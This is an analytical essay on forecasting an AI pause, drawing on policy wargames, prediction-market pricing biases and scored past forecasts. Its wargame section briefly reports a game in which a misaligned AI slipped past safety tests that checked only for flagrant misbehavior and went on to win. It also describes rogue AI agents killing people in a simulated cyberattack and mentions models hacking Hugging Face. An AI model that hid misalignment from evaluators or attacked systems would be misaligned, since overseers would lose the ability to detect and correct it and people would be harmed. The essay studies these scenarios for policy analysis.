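The facilitator now has to decide how much AI improved. Perhaps the American company made one month's progress instead of three, while the Chinese laboratory made two. The next round begins with a smaller American lead and a president under pressure to end the halt.

Whether these players paused AI depends on the definition of a pause. The order has a numerical threshold, a start date and legal force, so it would have met the criteria of Barnett's Manifold market on US training restrictions if issued before the deadline. It would not count as an international moratorium, and the most capable model in the game kept improving throughout.

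### What the organizers have published

The organizers report recurring themes and some reasons players did or didn't want to slow down, but none has published a count of how often players slowed or stopped AI.

*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on the experience of people who facilitated 43 games of Intelligence Rising over four years. It describes AI races as destabilizing. International agreements emerged repeatedly, but players had trouble making them robust. These findings rest on what facilitators noticed, and they may have remembered agreements that collapsed dramatically better than those that held uneventfully.

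The AI Futures Project had run its exercise more than 30 times when it published its *About Us* page. Most games ended with superintelligence. All of them included cyberattacks, some included an invasion of Taiwan, and a few included a third world war. The usual ending reveals little about how often players slowed AI down, because a game can include a slowdown and still reach superintelligence, as happens in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*.

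One participant described two variants. In one, the American president was much more worried about AI and more competent than the organizers expect a real president to be. He led an international agreement to pause for as long as possible, and the humans won easily. China was ready to accept almost any deal that gave it a share of the benefits, because the United States could expect to win the race if talks failed. China made a counterproposal, but even its economic partners, such as Brazil, wouldn't support it because they were afraid to oppose the Americans. In the other variant, China had the worried and competent leadership, the American government and companies behaved as players expected them to in real life, and the AIs won easily.

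China failed in that second game because it had nothing to offer the United States, which was ahead in the race and not worried about an AI takeover. The American companies' safety tests checked mainly for flagrant misbehavior, which the AI avoided, so they missed its misalignment and produced no alarming result that might have changed the president's mind. Kokotajlo thought China could have pushed harder for a deal, although the game began only about nine months before superintelligence.

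#### RAND's crisis meetings

RAND has run its exercises on a larger scale. Rich Girven of RAND reported 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, totaling more than 1,400 player-hours. At two hours a run, that averages 13 or 14 players per run.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of the scenario closest to a decision about slowing down. In it, China starts a $200 billion program to reach AGI within 12 months. An American company then announces that it has already crossed a threshold it regards as AGI and asks the government for support. Players who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American AI or hold back China's. Those who worried more about the danger to humanity were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing. Players often proposed more investment and looser energy rules to help the company.

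Another scenario begins with a cyberattack that takes over vehicles, robots and drones and kills 26 people in Los Angeles. In the second turn, players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried it out. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs from the spring of 2025. In every run, players wanted to shut down infected systems but doubted that the government could. They had no list of the vulnerable machines, many of which might be imported, and would need the cooperation of the companies that built them.

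Players also couldn't choose a policy toward China until they knew who was responsible. An attack by China would be an act of war, and the United States would want to move forces toward Taiwan. If a rogue AI were responsible, the United States would need to cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks. Players considered these responses incompatible. In all four runs, they wanted a back channel to Beijing in place before any such crisis.

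In the scenario, rogue AI agents spread worldwide, but Smith and colleagues don't list a halt to frontier training among the players' main proposals. In each run, some players instead wanted plans to keep AI research going during an attack, because they expected to need AI for defense. A crisis can therefore persuade officials to switch off particular systems but not to stop building new ones.

#### Games with officials in 2026

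*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three games for senior officials, one each in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe ran them with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian AI institute. Officials played cabinet members whose government had publicly backed and funded FlowGPT, an AI model that criminals were now using for cyberattacks.

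Restricting FlowGPT meant admitting a failure and acting against a national asset. The government also had no trustworthy way to evaluate the model, so it had to rely on the developer's account of the risks. In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable model that had few safeguards and that anyone could download. Any influence the cabinet had over FlowGPT's developer then mattered little, because criminals could switch to the other model.

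The American government had less reason to hesitate in June 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users. It had labeled the company a supply chain risk earlier that year, so restricting it didn't require an embarrassing reversal. If the fear of such a reversal holds governments back as it did in the European games, a government will find it easier to restrict a company it already distrusts than one it has funded.

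RAND also ran a scenario in which AI makes biological weapons easier to build. Players' proposals included biological surveillance, better intelligence and tracking how the dangerous capability spreads (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026, *Infinite Potential*). Each of these would help a government deal with a dangerous model after it exists.

| Exercise | Games | Players | Does anyone play China? |
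|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Rising | 43 | Usually four teams | Typically |
| AI Futures Project | More than 30 | 8–14 a game, including AI company researchers, congressional staffers and journalists | Yes |
| RAND, race to AGI | 6 | Role-played advisers to the US president | No |
| RAND, rogue AI agents | 4 | 50, of whom 17 were current or former US officials or their staff | No |
| RAND, biological weapons | 10 | 119, including senior officials | No |
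| RAND Europe, criminal misuse | 3 | 15–20 senior officials a game | No |

The 17 officials in the rogue-agent games were spread unevenly across four games. One group consisted of eleven officials, while another had one official and eleven analysts, nine of them junior.

### If someone counted the pauses

Suppose players stopped AI in none of 30 games. If the games were independent, a true rate of 9.5% would still produce that result one time in 20, because 0.905³⁰ ≈ 0.05. With four games, a true rate of 53% would produce no stops equally often. But the games aren't independent, because the same team writes the opening and often facilitates.

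These limits also apply only to the rate at which players would pause in more games of the same kind. Applying them to the real world requires trusting the facilitator's rulings. If the president's player attempts a halt in half of all games, a facilitator who lets 30% of attempts succeed will see a working pause in 15% of games, and one who lets 70% succeed will see it in 35%, even if the players behave identically. One person who had played the AI Futures game wished the simulation could respond accurately to creative strategies instead of depending on quick rulings by a busy game master.

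A game's starting point matters at least as much. The AI Futures exercise starts in April 2027, after an American company has built an AI that outperforms any human programmer and China has stolen it. The organizers chose that moment partly because they thought major government intervention was unlikely before anyone had automated AI research engineering. The order against Anthropic came ten months before the game's starting date, although a restriction on access may not be what they meant by major intervention. A game that starts after a crisis can measure only how players respond to it. If players stopped training in 60% of games that began with a deadly attack, and such an attack had a 10% chance of happening, this scenario would contribute six percentage points to the chance of a pause.

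The two variants with a worried president and a worried China show how much the result can depend on one line of a briefing. An organizer might report that players usually pause if most runs used the first variant, or that they rarely pause if most used the second.

The players aren't a random sample of future decision-makers. They have agreed to spend an afternoon thinking about an AI crisis, and RAND deliberately invited officials who had worked on AI or expressed interest in it. This probably makes pauses more common in the games than in a real cabinet, where some members might never have considered the risks. Including researchers from AI companies could have the opposite effect.

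It is unclear whether the low stakes of an exercise make players more or less likely to slow AI than real decision-makers would be. Halting training is easier for players because they don't lose a fortune or an election by doing it. But racing is also easier, because a player who starts a world war doesn't have to live through it.

The short playing time seems to make agreements more likely, because players can settle in half an hour what diplomats would negotiate for years. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took three years to negotiate and two more to take effect. *The Scramble*, a 2026 essay on how a president might come to slow AI, argues, however, that the decision would look more like the Cuban Missile Crisis, which about 15 advisers handled over 13 days, and that a rough interim deal would come before any elaborate treaty. If so, a dozen people in a room for two hours can imitate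 the decision to seek a halt fairly well, but they poorly imitate the following years, when inspectors have to find hidden chips and a new president may want to withdraw.

### Games beside scenarios and bets

Girven describes the goal of RAND's games as "not prediction but preparedness". Smith and colleagues defend gaming as a way to explore a problem when nobody yet knows which factors matter or how they are connected. Players with different jobs notice different obstacles and have their own reasons to resist one another's plans.

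The published results give this argument some support. An author writing about an American pause proposal might well have China make a counteroffer, but would be less likely to think of Brazil's reluctance to support it. But authors can catch problems on their own. While drafting a US–China pause for its next scenario, the AI Futures Project realized that a robust agreement needed verification technology that didn't exist, so it added a crash program earlier in the story to develop it. Games are probably better at exposing a refusal than a missing technology, since a facilitator in a hurry can assume that inspections work.

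In both the games and the scenarios, American willingness to slow down matters more than Chinese willingness. China seeks a mutual slowdown in *AI 2027* and doesn't get one, much as in the game with a worried China. In *AI 2040*, an American president proposes one and China accepts, much as in the game with a worried president. But the same organization produced all four, so their agreement is weak evidence. RAND's games on the race to AGI are a better check. Their players divided over whether losing the lead was worse than losing control, as the committee did in *AI 2027*.

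The game in which a worried president obtained a pause was much more encouraging than Alexander's estimate of a 15% chance that US–China talks would produce a good pause if the United States wanted one. But it was a single game with an unusually competent president, and Alexander expected the real administration to mishandle the talks. Metaculus users gave a 5% chance of a US–China treaty limiting AGI before 2030. That forecast is compatible with either view, because it also includes the chance that no president tries to get a treaty.

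An incident in the summer of 2026 partly tested what RAND's players said about blame. When OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, OpenAI itself identified them as the attackers, so nobody had reason to suspect China. The US and Chinese governments had already agreed to hold talks on AI, but no joint halt followed. Knowing that an AI was responsible was evidently not enough to produce one, though the attack was far smaller than the one in the game and killed nobody.

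## Why prices for rare and distant events mislead

Unlike players in a tabletop exercise, traders lose money when they misjudge the odds of a pause. This gives them a reason to correct a wrong price, but only if doing so pays better than other uses of their money, which it often doesn't when the event is unlikely or years away.

### Tied-up money

Suppose a Yes share on a pause within two years costs 3 cents, and a trader is certain there will be no pause. She can buy No at 97 cents and collect a dollar at the deadline, which earns her about 1.5% a year. A bond might pay 4%, so she buys the bond instead. The market price can therefore keep implying a 3% chance of a pause even if nobody expects one.

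In 2025 Polymarket had a market on whether Jesus Christ would return that year, and No cost about 96 cents for months. Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, calculate that a No buyer would have earned roughly 4.2% for locking up money for most of the year. Traders could therefore have been almost certain of the outcome and still left Yes at 4%. They also examined 4,273 Polymarket markets in which one side stayed at 90 cents or more, and found that the price fell short of the eventual payoff by about 1.7 cents more for every extra 100 days until settlement. Traders wanting a return of 3% to 7% a year on locked-up money would explain 48% to 88% of this pattern.

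When bets tie up traders' money, low prices tend to end up too high rather than too low. Maresca (2026) explains why in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, using prices near 20 cents. If an event has a 20% chance and Yes costs 18 cents, a Yes buyer can expect to earn 11%. If Yes costs 22 cents, the price is off by the same amount, but a No buyer has to put up 78 cents and can expect to earn less than 3%, so traders have less reason to correct it.

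Estimates of the effect's size vary widely. Maresca cites a study of Intrade, an older exchange, that found errors of 4.7 to 10.9 percentage points on distant events. In Maresca's own simulation, which used language models as traders, moving the deadline from four days to two years added only 0.72 points of error. The Intrade figures may be too high because traders also know less about distant events, and the simulated figure may be too low because language models sometimes trade more rationally than people do.

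Both large exchanges now pay interest to reduce the problem. In October 2024 Kalshi began paying 4.05% a year on cash and on open positions in any market (*Great deal. Bad graphic design*). By March 2026 the rate was 3.50%, according to Kalshi. Polymarket began paying 4.00% in September 2025, but only in certain markets (*What are we doing?*). With Kalshi's interest, the No share at 97 cents earns about 5% a year instead of 1.5%. A trader who wants 4% would keep buying No until it cost about 99 cents, lowering the implied chance of a pause to about 1%.

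In Maresca's simulation, paying interest removed about 83% of the loss of accuracy on distant events, and traders put 62% of their wealth into the market instead of 17%. Gebele and Matthes found that near-certain contracts do trade closer to a dollar on Kalshi than on Polymarket, although the exchanges differ in other ways. They also noted that a trader can earn 4% at almost no risk by holding both Yes and No in a Polymarket market that pays interest, which may make the markets without interest even less attractive.

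Hazard rates can be used to check quickly whether tied-up money could explain a price. The hazard rate h implied by a Yes price is also the continuously compounded yearly return on a No share if the event never happens. If traders buy No only when it returns at least r a year, the true hazard rate could be as low as h − r.

Kalshi's contract on a company pause was priced at 10% in June 2026, which implied an annual rate of 0.18. Subtracting 0.04, for traders who want a 4% annual return, lowers the probability to about 8%, and the interest Kalshi pays makes even that adjustment mostly unnecessary. The return traders want could distort the price much more in Kendiukhov's Manifold market on an international moratorium before 2034. Its price of 23% implied an annual rate of 0.034, so a No buyer would earn only 3.4% a year if no moratorium happened. If traders wanted 4%, the price could have stayed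 at 23% even if all of them thought a moratorium impossible. Metaculus forecasts don't have this problem because forecasters don't put up any money.

### Overpriced long shots

Bettors have long paid too much for unlikely outcomes, both at racetracks and on exchanges. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, tested this on 588 million Polymarket trades. In political markets, people who bought shares for less than 10 cents lost 46% of the money they spent, or 16% with each market weighted equally. In technology markets, they lost 19% of the money they spent, though this could be due to chance, and 21% with each market weighted equally.

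If a 5-cent share loses 16% on average, the event has a 4.2% chance. If it loses 46%, the chance is 2.7%. Across all topics, however, the average loss became a 4% gain when the researchers grouped related contracts and counted each group once, because groups with many contracts, such as one for every candidate in an election, had done worse. Many pause contracts stand alone, so the average loss may exaggerate how overpriced they are.

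Kalshi's long shots did worse still. Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026), in *Makers and Takers*, found that contracts costing 10 cents or less lost over 60% of the money spent on them. All the prices came from the last ten days before a market closed, so tied-up money can't be the main cause. The study's model reproduces the pattern if the average trader's belief lies 9% of the way from the true probability toward 50%. Such a trader would give an event with a 3% chance

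3% + 0.09 × (50% − 3%) ≈ 7.2%.

A slight misjudgment can therefore more than double the estimate for a rare event but barely change the estimate for one with a 45% chance.

Traders also seem to prefer betting that something will happen. In *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, Bartlett and O'Hara (2026) compared Kalshi's markets about a specific company or person with those about broad measures such as inflation. In the markets about a company or person, Yes contracts were overpriced at every price level, including the middle of the range. A market on whether Anthropic will pause is of this type.

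### Fees, spreads and small sums

When a trader accepts an existing offer, Kalshi charges a fee of 7% × P × (1 − P) per contract, where P is the price in dollars, and rounds the total up to the next cent. On a No contract bought at 97 cents, the fee is about 0.2 cents, or 7% of the 3-cent profit if the contract wins. Because of the rounding, someone who buys a single contract pays a full cent, a third of the profit. Traders who post offers and wait pay a quarter of the rate, according to *PredictionMarketBench* (2026), a test for AI trading agents.

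The formula gives the same fee for Yes at 3 cents as for No at 97 cents. Whelan showed in *How Do Prediction Market Fees Affect Prices and Participants?* that equal fees on both sides don't necessarily push a price away from the true probability. But these fees discourage people from correcting a price that is already wrong.

The gap between buying and selling prices usually costs traders more than the fee. In a hypothetical example on Polymarket, the best offer to buy Yes is 2 cents and the best offer to sell is 10 cents, so the site displays the midpoint, 6%. A trader who believes the chance is 3% can't profit right away, because Yes costs 10 cents and No costs 98, and she thinks they are worth 3 and 97. She could instead offer to sell Yes at 5 cents, which would lower the displayed probability to 3.5% without any trade.

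In the study by Bürgi and colleagues, Kalshi's prices were whole numbers of cents from 1 to 99, so an event with a one-in-a-thousand chance would still show as at least 1%.

On most contracts there isn't much money to trade against. Bürgi and colleagues report that in May 2025, six days before the government published the April inflation figure, a Kalshi contract on it had $33.60 of Yes shares on offer at the best price. Traders can push up the price of a long shot especially cheaply. Someone who buys 3,000 Yes shares at 10 cents spends $300, while a trader who believes the chance is 3% has to put up $2,700 to take the other side. If that estimate is right, the second trader makes $210 on average but has a 3% chance of losing the full $2,700. Many people who spot the error won't bother to bet against it, because they would also have to read the rules closely enough to be confident in their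 estimate.

#### Play money

Manifold's traders have even less to gain. At the 2023 exchange rate of about 100 mana to the dollar, the 22,000 mana that traders bet in total on Barnett's market about US training restrictions was worth about $220. A trader who knew the right answer would have earned a few dollars and a higher ranking.

Those rewards evidently motivate some people, and Manifold's users have produced many sensible forecasts. But mana can also get stuck in a distant market, so a user who wants to climb the rankings this year would rather bet on next month's model releases than on a treaty in 2033. Asterisk couldn't compare Manifold's accuracy with that of the real-money exchanges because too few of their questions overlapped.

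### Who trades, and what insiders know

The median Kalshi trade is $35 in the data Bürgi and colleagues used. Bartlett and O'Hara report that large institutions account for only about 5% of matched bids. Big stock-trading firms have mostly stayed away, partly because they cannot hedge a bet on an event.

Some traders have inside information. Before the 2026 Super Bowl, fraternity brothers of Jeff Bezos's stepson heard about the family's plans and bet that Bezos wouldn't attend. The price of Yes on his attending fell from about 70 cents to 30, and he didn't attend. Bartlett and O'Hara cite an estimate that suspiciously well-timed trades on Kalshi and Polymarket have earned about $143 million.

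Astral Codex Ten argues that insider trading is bad for other traders but good for anyone who only wants an accurate probability. The best test of this for AI is a May 2023 Manifold market on whether another well-recognized statement about AI risk would appear by the end of the month. Its creator already knew that the Center for AI Safety was preparing its statement on extinction, which the center published on May 30.

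*Manifold Predicted the AI Extinction Statement and CAIS Wanted it Deleted*, an account from Manifold's team, reports that traders without inside knowledge quickly bet the price down from 50% to 10%. People who had seen or heard about the statement then bought Yes, and the price stayed around 50% for much of the remaining time. A price of 10% would have earned a Brier score of 0.81, compared with 0.20 for a price of 55%, so the insiders made the forecast far more accurate.

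The insiders could have made the market price even more accurate. A few of them agreed not to buy above 55%, so they could keep buying cheap shares. Some flooded the comments with jokes, which convinced other users that the high price was a prank. One of the site's best forecasters was 95% sure that insiders were trading but couldn't tell whether they knew the date. The day before publication, he put the chance at 55%, bet No, and lost. The price reached 92% only when Katja Grace, who had signed the statement, saw it go online and bought Yes.

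The Center for AI Safety wanted time to collect signatures and prepare for the press, so it asked the market's creator to delete the market. Manifold declined to delete it. The creator hid some comments and unlisted the market, which made users more curious. One reader of Manifold's account advised the site never to delete a market because of its subject, since careful observers would learn something from the deletion.

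A company pause could also attract insider trading. OpenAI's staff knew about its two-week pause before the public did, and Asterisk notes that the company fired an employee in 2026 for trading on prediction markets. If some employees trade Kalshi's pause contract despite the exchange's ban, other traders may stay away, leaving the market thinner.

### Disputes over settlement

The less likely an event is, the more a mistaken ruling matters to its price. Suppose a pause has a 2% chance, and there is a 5% chance that the exchange will rule Yes even though nothing deserving the name has happened. A Yes share is then worth

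0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 6.9 cents,

and most of that value comes from the possible error.

Astral Codex Ten describes several disputes over the meaning of a single word. Traders bet over $100 million on whether Ukraine's president would wear a suit, and the token holders who decide Polymarket's disputes switched sides several times before settling on No. After American forces captured Venezuela's president in January 2026, Polymarket ruled that this wasn't an "invasion", because its rules required an attempt to control territory. Words like "pause" and "moratorium" are open to the same kind of dispute.

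A market can also resolve incorrectly because its source is wrong. A Polymarket contract on whether Russia would capture a Ukrainian town was resolved using maps from a research institute. Hours before the deadline, someone there changed the map to show a capture that hadn't happened, and the market resolved Yes. The institute said it hadn't approved the change, and it parted ways with a staff member.

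Astral Codex Ten points out that such cases are rare among the thousands of markets that resolve each month, and describes only one of its examples as a real breakdown of the system. Errors that rare matter little for a contract trading near 50%, but if one market in a hundred resolved wrongly, that risk could account for a third of the price of a contract trading at 3%.

### When a price affects the decision

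A market's price can change the chance of a pause, because the people who decide whether to pause can see it. Suppose the chance would be 5% if nobody published any odds, and each percentage point on the price adds half a point to the real chance because a high price makes a pause look normal to rival companies. The price is then correct only at 10%, since 5% + 0.5 × 10% = 10%. If each point instead removes half a point, because a high price alarms investors who press the company to keep training, the correct price is about 3.3%. In both cases traders may forecast perfectly, but the price doesn't show the 5% chance that would have existed without the market.

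The clearest real case is that of Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, who ended a call with investors by reading out words that people had bet he would or wouldn't say. The market was worth about $50,000 and Armstrong about $10 billion, so he wasn't doing it for the money. An executive could settle Kalshi's loosely worded pause contract almost as easily, by announcing a short halt to one small project for safety reasons. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) models a trader who can push an outcome. Ordinary traders who bought the contract bear the loss, even if they never dealt with the manipulator.

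For now, market prices on an AI pause probably have little influence on companies or governments. Asterisk found no evidence that anyone was paying attention to markets on policy outcomes, even the accurate ones.

### Bets on a damaged world

A dollar is more useful in some futures than in others. Suppose a pause has a 10% chance, and half of that chance comes from a pause that follows a disaster, after which a dollar buys only what 20 cents buys today. A Yes share is then worth 5 + 1 = 6 cents in today's terms, and a No share is worth 90. The price would settle near 6/(6 + 90), or about 6%, even if every trader believed the chance was 10%.

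Prices can also overstate the chance of a pause. If disaster strikes only when nobody pauses, some of the No payouts are worthless. With the same 10% chance of a pause, and a 10% chance that AI development continues and makes money useless, Yes is worth 10 cents and No is worth 80, so the price would be about 11%. An investor with a lot of money in AI companies might pay even more for Yes, as insurance against a pause that would hurt those shares.

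Traders face a related problem in a Polymarket contract on whether the United States will default on its debt by 2027, one of the near-certain cases that Gebele and Matthes checked. Polymarket has paid winners in a digital coin designed to be worth one dollar, and an American default might reduce the value of both the coin and the dollar. They could compare that contract with the cost of insuring US government debt, but no such insurance market exists for an AI moratorium.

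These effects are probably small for a two-week company pause, which wouldn't change the value of a dollar. They matter more for distant and drastic events. A trader who expects AI to transform or wreck the economy by 2030 has little reason to lock up money until 2034, and traders with that view may know the most about AI.

### Are the errors small enough to ignore?

Defenders of prediction markets have good evidence that the usual error is small. Whelan, who helped write the study of Kalshi's long shots, still calls its prices "generally pretty good forecasts" in *Presentation on Prediction Markets and their Future*, and expects both biases and fees to shrink. A bettor's 19% loss can also mean only a small error for someone who reads the price as a forecast. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found that Polymarket shares below 10 cents were off by only about a quarter of a percentage point on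 average. Whether those prices were too high or too low depended on how they weighted the markets.

Heavy trading seems to make prices more accurate in some cases. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) compares statistical models with Kalshi's election prices. One model clearly beat the prices in 24 House districts, where the contracts were new and had attracted little money. No model had an advantage in Senate races, which drew forty times as much money. According to the paper, the House result could also reflect one bad week. Asterisk found that volume improved accuracy only in markets lasting at least 90 days. Most pause contracts last longer than that, so heavy trading should make their prices more accurate if it occurs.

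The table compares them with other markets on Kalshi and Polymarket.

| Market | Trading volume |
|---|---|
| Median market on a risk such as war or a bank failure | $82,000 |
| Median market on a policy outcome, late 2025 | $30,000 |
| Average Kalshi COVID-19 market, from July 2021 | $8,000 |
| Polymarket: US AI safety bill before 2027 | About $99,000 (June 2026) |
| Polymarket: data-center moratorium before 2027 | $50,534 (May 2026) |
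| Kalshi: company pauses AI research | $5,019 or $27,258, depending on the count |

Asterisk considered the COVID-19 markets too small to be credible. A week before the Omicron variant arrived, one of them put the chance that German cases would exceed 35,000 in a week at the end of 2021 at only 3%, and it resolved Yes. Kalshi's pause contract is either smaller than those markets or roughly the size of an ordinary policy market.

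The safety-bill contract passes the test more easily, yet its price fell 19 points on about $1,000 of trading. Bürgi and colleagues also found that long shots on Kalshi were overpriced at every level of volume. The bias was strongest in the least-traded fifth of contracts and varied little with volume among the rest. Total volume includes every trade since a market opened, but traders can correct a mistake only with the money they are willing to commit the day they see it.

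## How accurate these forecasts have been

About a dozen forecasts of a pause or binding restriction now have a known outcome and a recorded probability that can be dated at least roughly. Scoring these forecasts tests their accuracy more directly than studying the biases that may have distorted them.

The last column of the table shows the Brier score, the squared gap between forecast and outcome.

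| Question | Forecast | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| US commits to legal restrictions on large training runs before 2025 (Manifold) | 5%, September 2024 | No | 0.05² = 0.0025 |
| US restricts computing capacity before 2026 (Metaculus) | 0.1%, December 2024 | No | 0.001² = 0.000001 |
| Same event (Manifold) | 2%, April 2025 | No | 0.02² = 0.0004 |
| OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic announces a pause on large runs before 2026 (Manifold) | 12%, probably late 2024 | No | 0.12² = 0.0144 |
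| Same event (Metaculus) | 2.5%, probably 2025 | No | 0.025² = 0.0006 |
| Federal law substantively regulates AI before 2026 (RAND Forecasting Initiative) | 4%, May 2025 | No | 0.04² = 0.0016 |
| US limits computation for training by 2025 (AI Pathways) | 10%, or 30% after an AI catastrophe; May 2023 | No | 0.01 or 0.09 |
| US requires reporting of large training runs by 2026 (AI Pathways) | 15%, May 2023 | Yes, on the likelier reading | 0.85² = 0.7225 |
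| Claude Fable 5 restored to US customers by June 22, 2026 (Polymarket) | 57%, about June 15 | No | 0.57² = 0.3249 |
| Restored by June 26 (Polymarket) | 25%, June 24 | No | 0.25² = 0.0625 |
| Restored by July 3 (Polymarket) | 24%, June 30 | Yes | 0.76² = 0.5776 |
| Restored by July 31 (Polymarket) | 91%, June 24 | Yes | 0.09² = 0.0081 |

The scores for the forecasts in the first six rows total less than 0.02. The reporting forecast alone scores 37 times that total, so the group's measured accuracy depends mostly on whether a rule that lasted under fifteen months counts as a Yes.

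The last four rows are about how long a restriction would stay in place. Their average score is 0.24, barely better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. But a single event, Fable 5's return around July 1, decided all four, and prices from other days would have given a different average.

Some forecasts are left out because either the price or the outcome is missing. We have no price for Polymarket's 2025 contract on an AI safety bill, and no settlement for Kalshi's contract on a company pause. Three small Manifold markets, also left out, would have made the record look worse. In September 2024 traders gave a 21% chance that a developed country would limit computation for AI training by 2026, and a 27% chance that a US law would substantially slow AI. In December 2025 they still gave a 34% chance that a national safety law would be in force before 2026. If all three markets resolved No,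 as events suggest, their scores are 0.04, 0.07 and 0.12.

Metaculus' workshop also produced two easy successes. Participants gave an 8.5% chance that the American president would publicly oppose an AI race by 2025, and a 5% chance that the Chinese president would. Neither is known to have done so, though public opposition alone wouldn't have restricted anyone.

### What a run of correct Nos can prove

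The first six rows cover only four separate events, none of which happened. The chance of that was 96% (0.99⁴) if each event had a 1% probability, and 66% (0.9⁴) if each had a 10% probability. The outcome was therefore only about 1.5 times as likely at 1% as at 10%. Someone who began by thinking the two probabilities equally likely to be right should now put 59% on the lower one.

Each further No multiplies that factor by 0.99/0.9, or 1.1. After 29 Nos in a row, a true chance of 10% would be hard to defend, because a run that long would then occur less than 5% of the time. But even if the true chance were 1%, there would be a 25% probability of at least one Yes among the 29, which would spoil the test.

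A more dependable test needs about 61 independent questions. If at most two of them resolved Yes, an analyst could conclude that the chance was nearer 1% than 10%. That rule would be wrong about 5% of the time if the true chance were 10%, and about 2% of the time if it were 1%. At the current rate of four questions in three years, collecting 61 would take until about 2070. The questions also wouldn't be independent, since the same Congress and the same few companies determined all four outcomes so far.

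As long as every question resolves No, the forecaster who gives the lowest probability gets the best score. If the true chance is 10%, a forecaster who answers 10% scores 0.01 on each No, and one who answers 1% scores 0.0001, where lower is better. The second forecaster is overconfident but stays ahead until the first Yes, which cancels the lead from about 17 Nos.

### The platforms' record on other subjects

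With so few pause questions, the platforms' accuracy on other events is better evidence of their calibration. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, analyzed 292 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket. For a price p and a true chance q, the study estimates the equation

log[q/(1 − q)] = a + b · log[p/(1 − p)].

If a is zero and b is 1, events happen as often as prices imply. If b is greater than 1, prices are too close to 50%, so cheap contracts win less often than their prices imply. For political contracts, the average b was 1.64 on Kalshi and 1.31 on Polymarket. If a is zero, a 10-cent price corresponds to a chance of about 2.7% on Kalshi and 5.3% on Polymarket. This is consistent with the large losses other researchers found among buyers of long shots on both exchanges.

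Le left out trades below 5 cents, so applying the equation to a 2% price is guesswork. The correction can also make a forecast less accurate. Kalshi's contract on a company pause stood at 10% in June 2026, which the equation lowers to 2.7%. If OpenAI's pause counts, the Brier score (lower is better) is 0.81 for the original price and 0.95 for the corrected one.

Forecasts can have a low Brier score and still be poorly calibrated. *Polymarket Calibration Analysis Across 4 Domains* found that election markets had very low scores, because many of their contracts trade close to 0 or 1, but comparatively large gaps between prices and how often events happened. In basketball markets, prices closely matched how often events happened, but the scores were poor because games are hard to predict. Like the election contracts, most pause questions have small errors because their answers are easy to predict.

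For the same reason, the scores of different groups are hard to compare. *Empirical calibration of Polymarket* reports a score of 0.025 for Polymarket's prices a day before settlement. Superforecasters scored 0.15 to 0.20 in an earlier geopolitical tournament, but their questions were harder.

ForecastBench, a test of AI forecasters, takes questions from Metaculus, Manifold, Polymarket and RAND's platform. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) scored the human forecasts and prices on 3,175 of those questions and got a Brier score of 0.077. Half of the questions in the test had forecasts or prices within five points of 0 or 100%, which again makes for good scores. Because the result pools all four platforms, it can't show whether Metaculus's 2% forecasts are better than Manifold's.

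#### Accuracy and time

In Dominus's data, forecasts and prices from ten days earlier scored 0.084, so ten days of news improved accuracy by about 9%. On election markets, the average gap between prices and how often the outcomes occurred fell from about 6.8 percentage points five months ahead to 3.3 on the last day. Bürgi and colleagues also found that Kalshi's prices grew more accurate as markets neared closing.

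Political prices on Kalshi don't follow this pattern neatly. The slope b was 1.83 between two days and a week before settlement and slightly lower, at 1.73, more than a month before. Traders were evidently too cautious about politics even a few days before settlement.

Even the studies' longest horizons are short for a treaty forecast, and accuracy over 24 years can't be inferred from accuracy over five months. Le put all horizons longer than a month in one category, whereas Kendiukhov's market on an international moratorium runs until the end of 2033 and a Metaculus question on computing capacity runs until 2050.

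#### Laws and orders

Le's political category combines elections with government policy. These are different forecasting problems because an election produces a winner on a fixed date, while a bill can die without a vote. Most of the evidence on forecasts of AI legislation is therefore the short record in the table.

Forecasters correctly expected Congress to do little. Their one large error was on President Biden's reporting rule, which did not need a vote in Congress.

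### How forecasters did on AI progress

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a much larger test in 2022, when 169 superforecasters and subject experts predicted developments in AI, climate, nuclear weapons and disease. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants badly underestimated AI progress.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Subject experts' probability |
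|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On average, superforecasters gave a 9.7% probability to what happened, while experts gave 24.6%. Across all 38 questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, so they didn't underestimate every kind of change. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

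Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median forecast was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but there was only weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule. The institute attributes the rules' success partly to questions about unlikely events that didn't occur.

#### Whether the error carries over to policy

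The tournament's resolved AI questions covered only what AI could do, so they didn't test forecasts of AI policy. But there are two reasons to expect some of the same error in policy forecasts. First, if dangerous abilities arrive earlier than forecasters expect, accidents and official alarm should too. The restrictions and pauses of 2026 did follow new capabilities, especially in hacking. Second, forecasters who expect slow progress may never consider what a government would do about a model they think is ten years away.

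However, the no-change rule works far better for legislation than for AI. It would have given the correct answer, No, for every question in the table about federal statutes. Someone who had perfectly foreseen the new models in 2022 could still have overestimated how likely Congress was to legislate.

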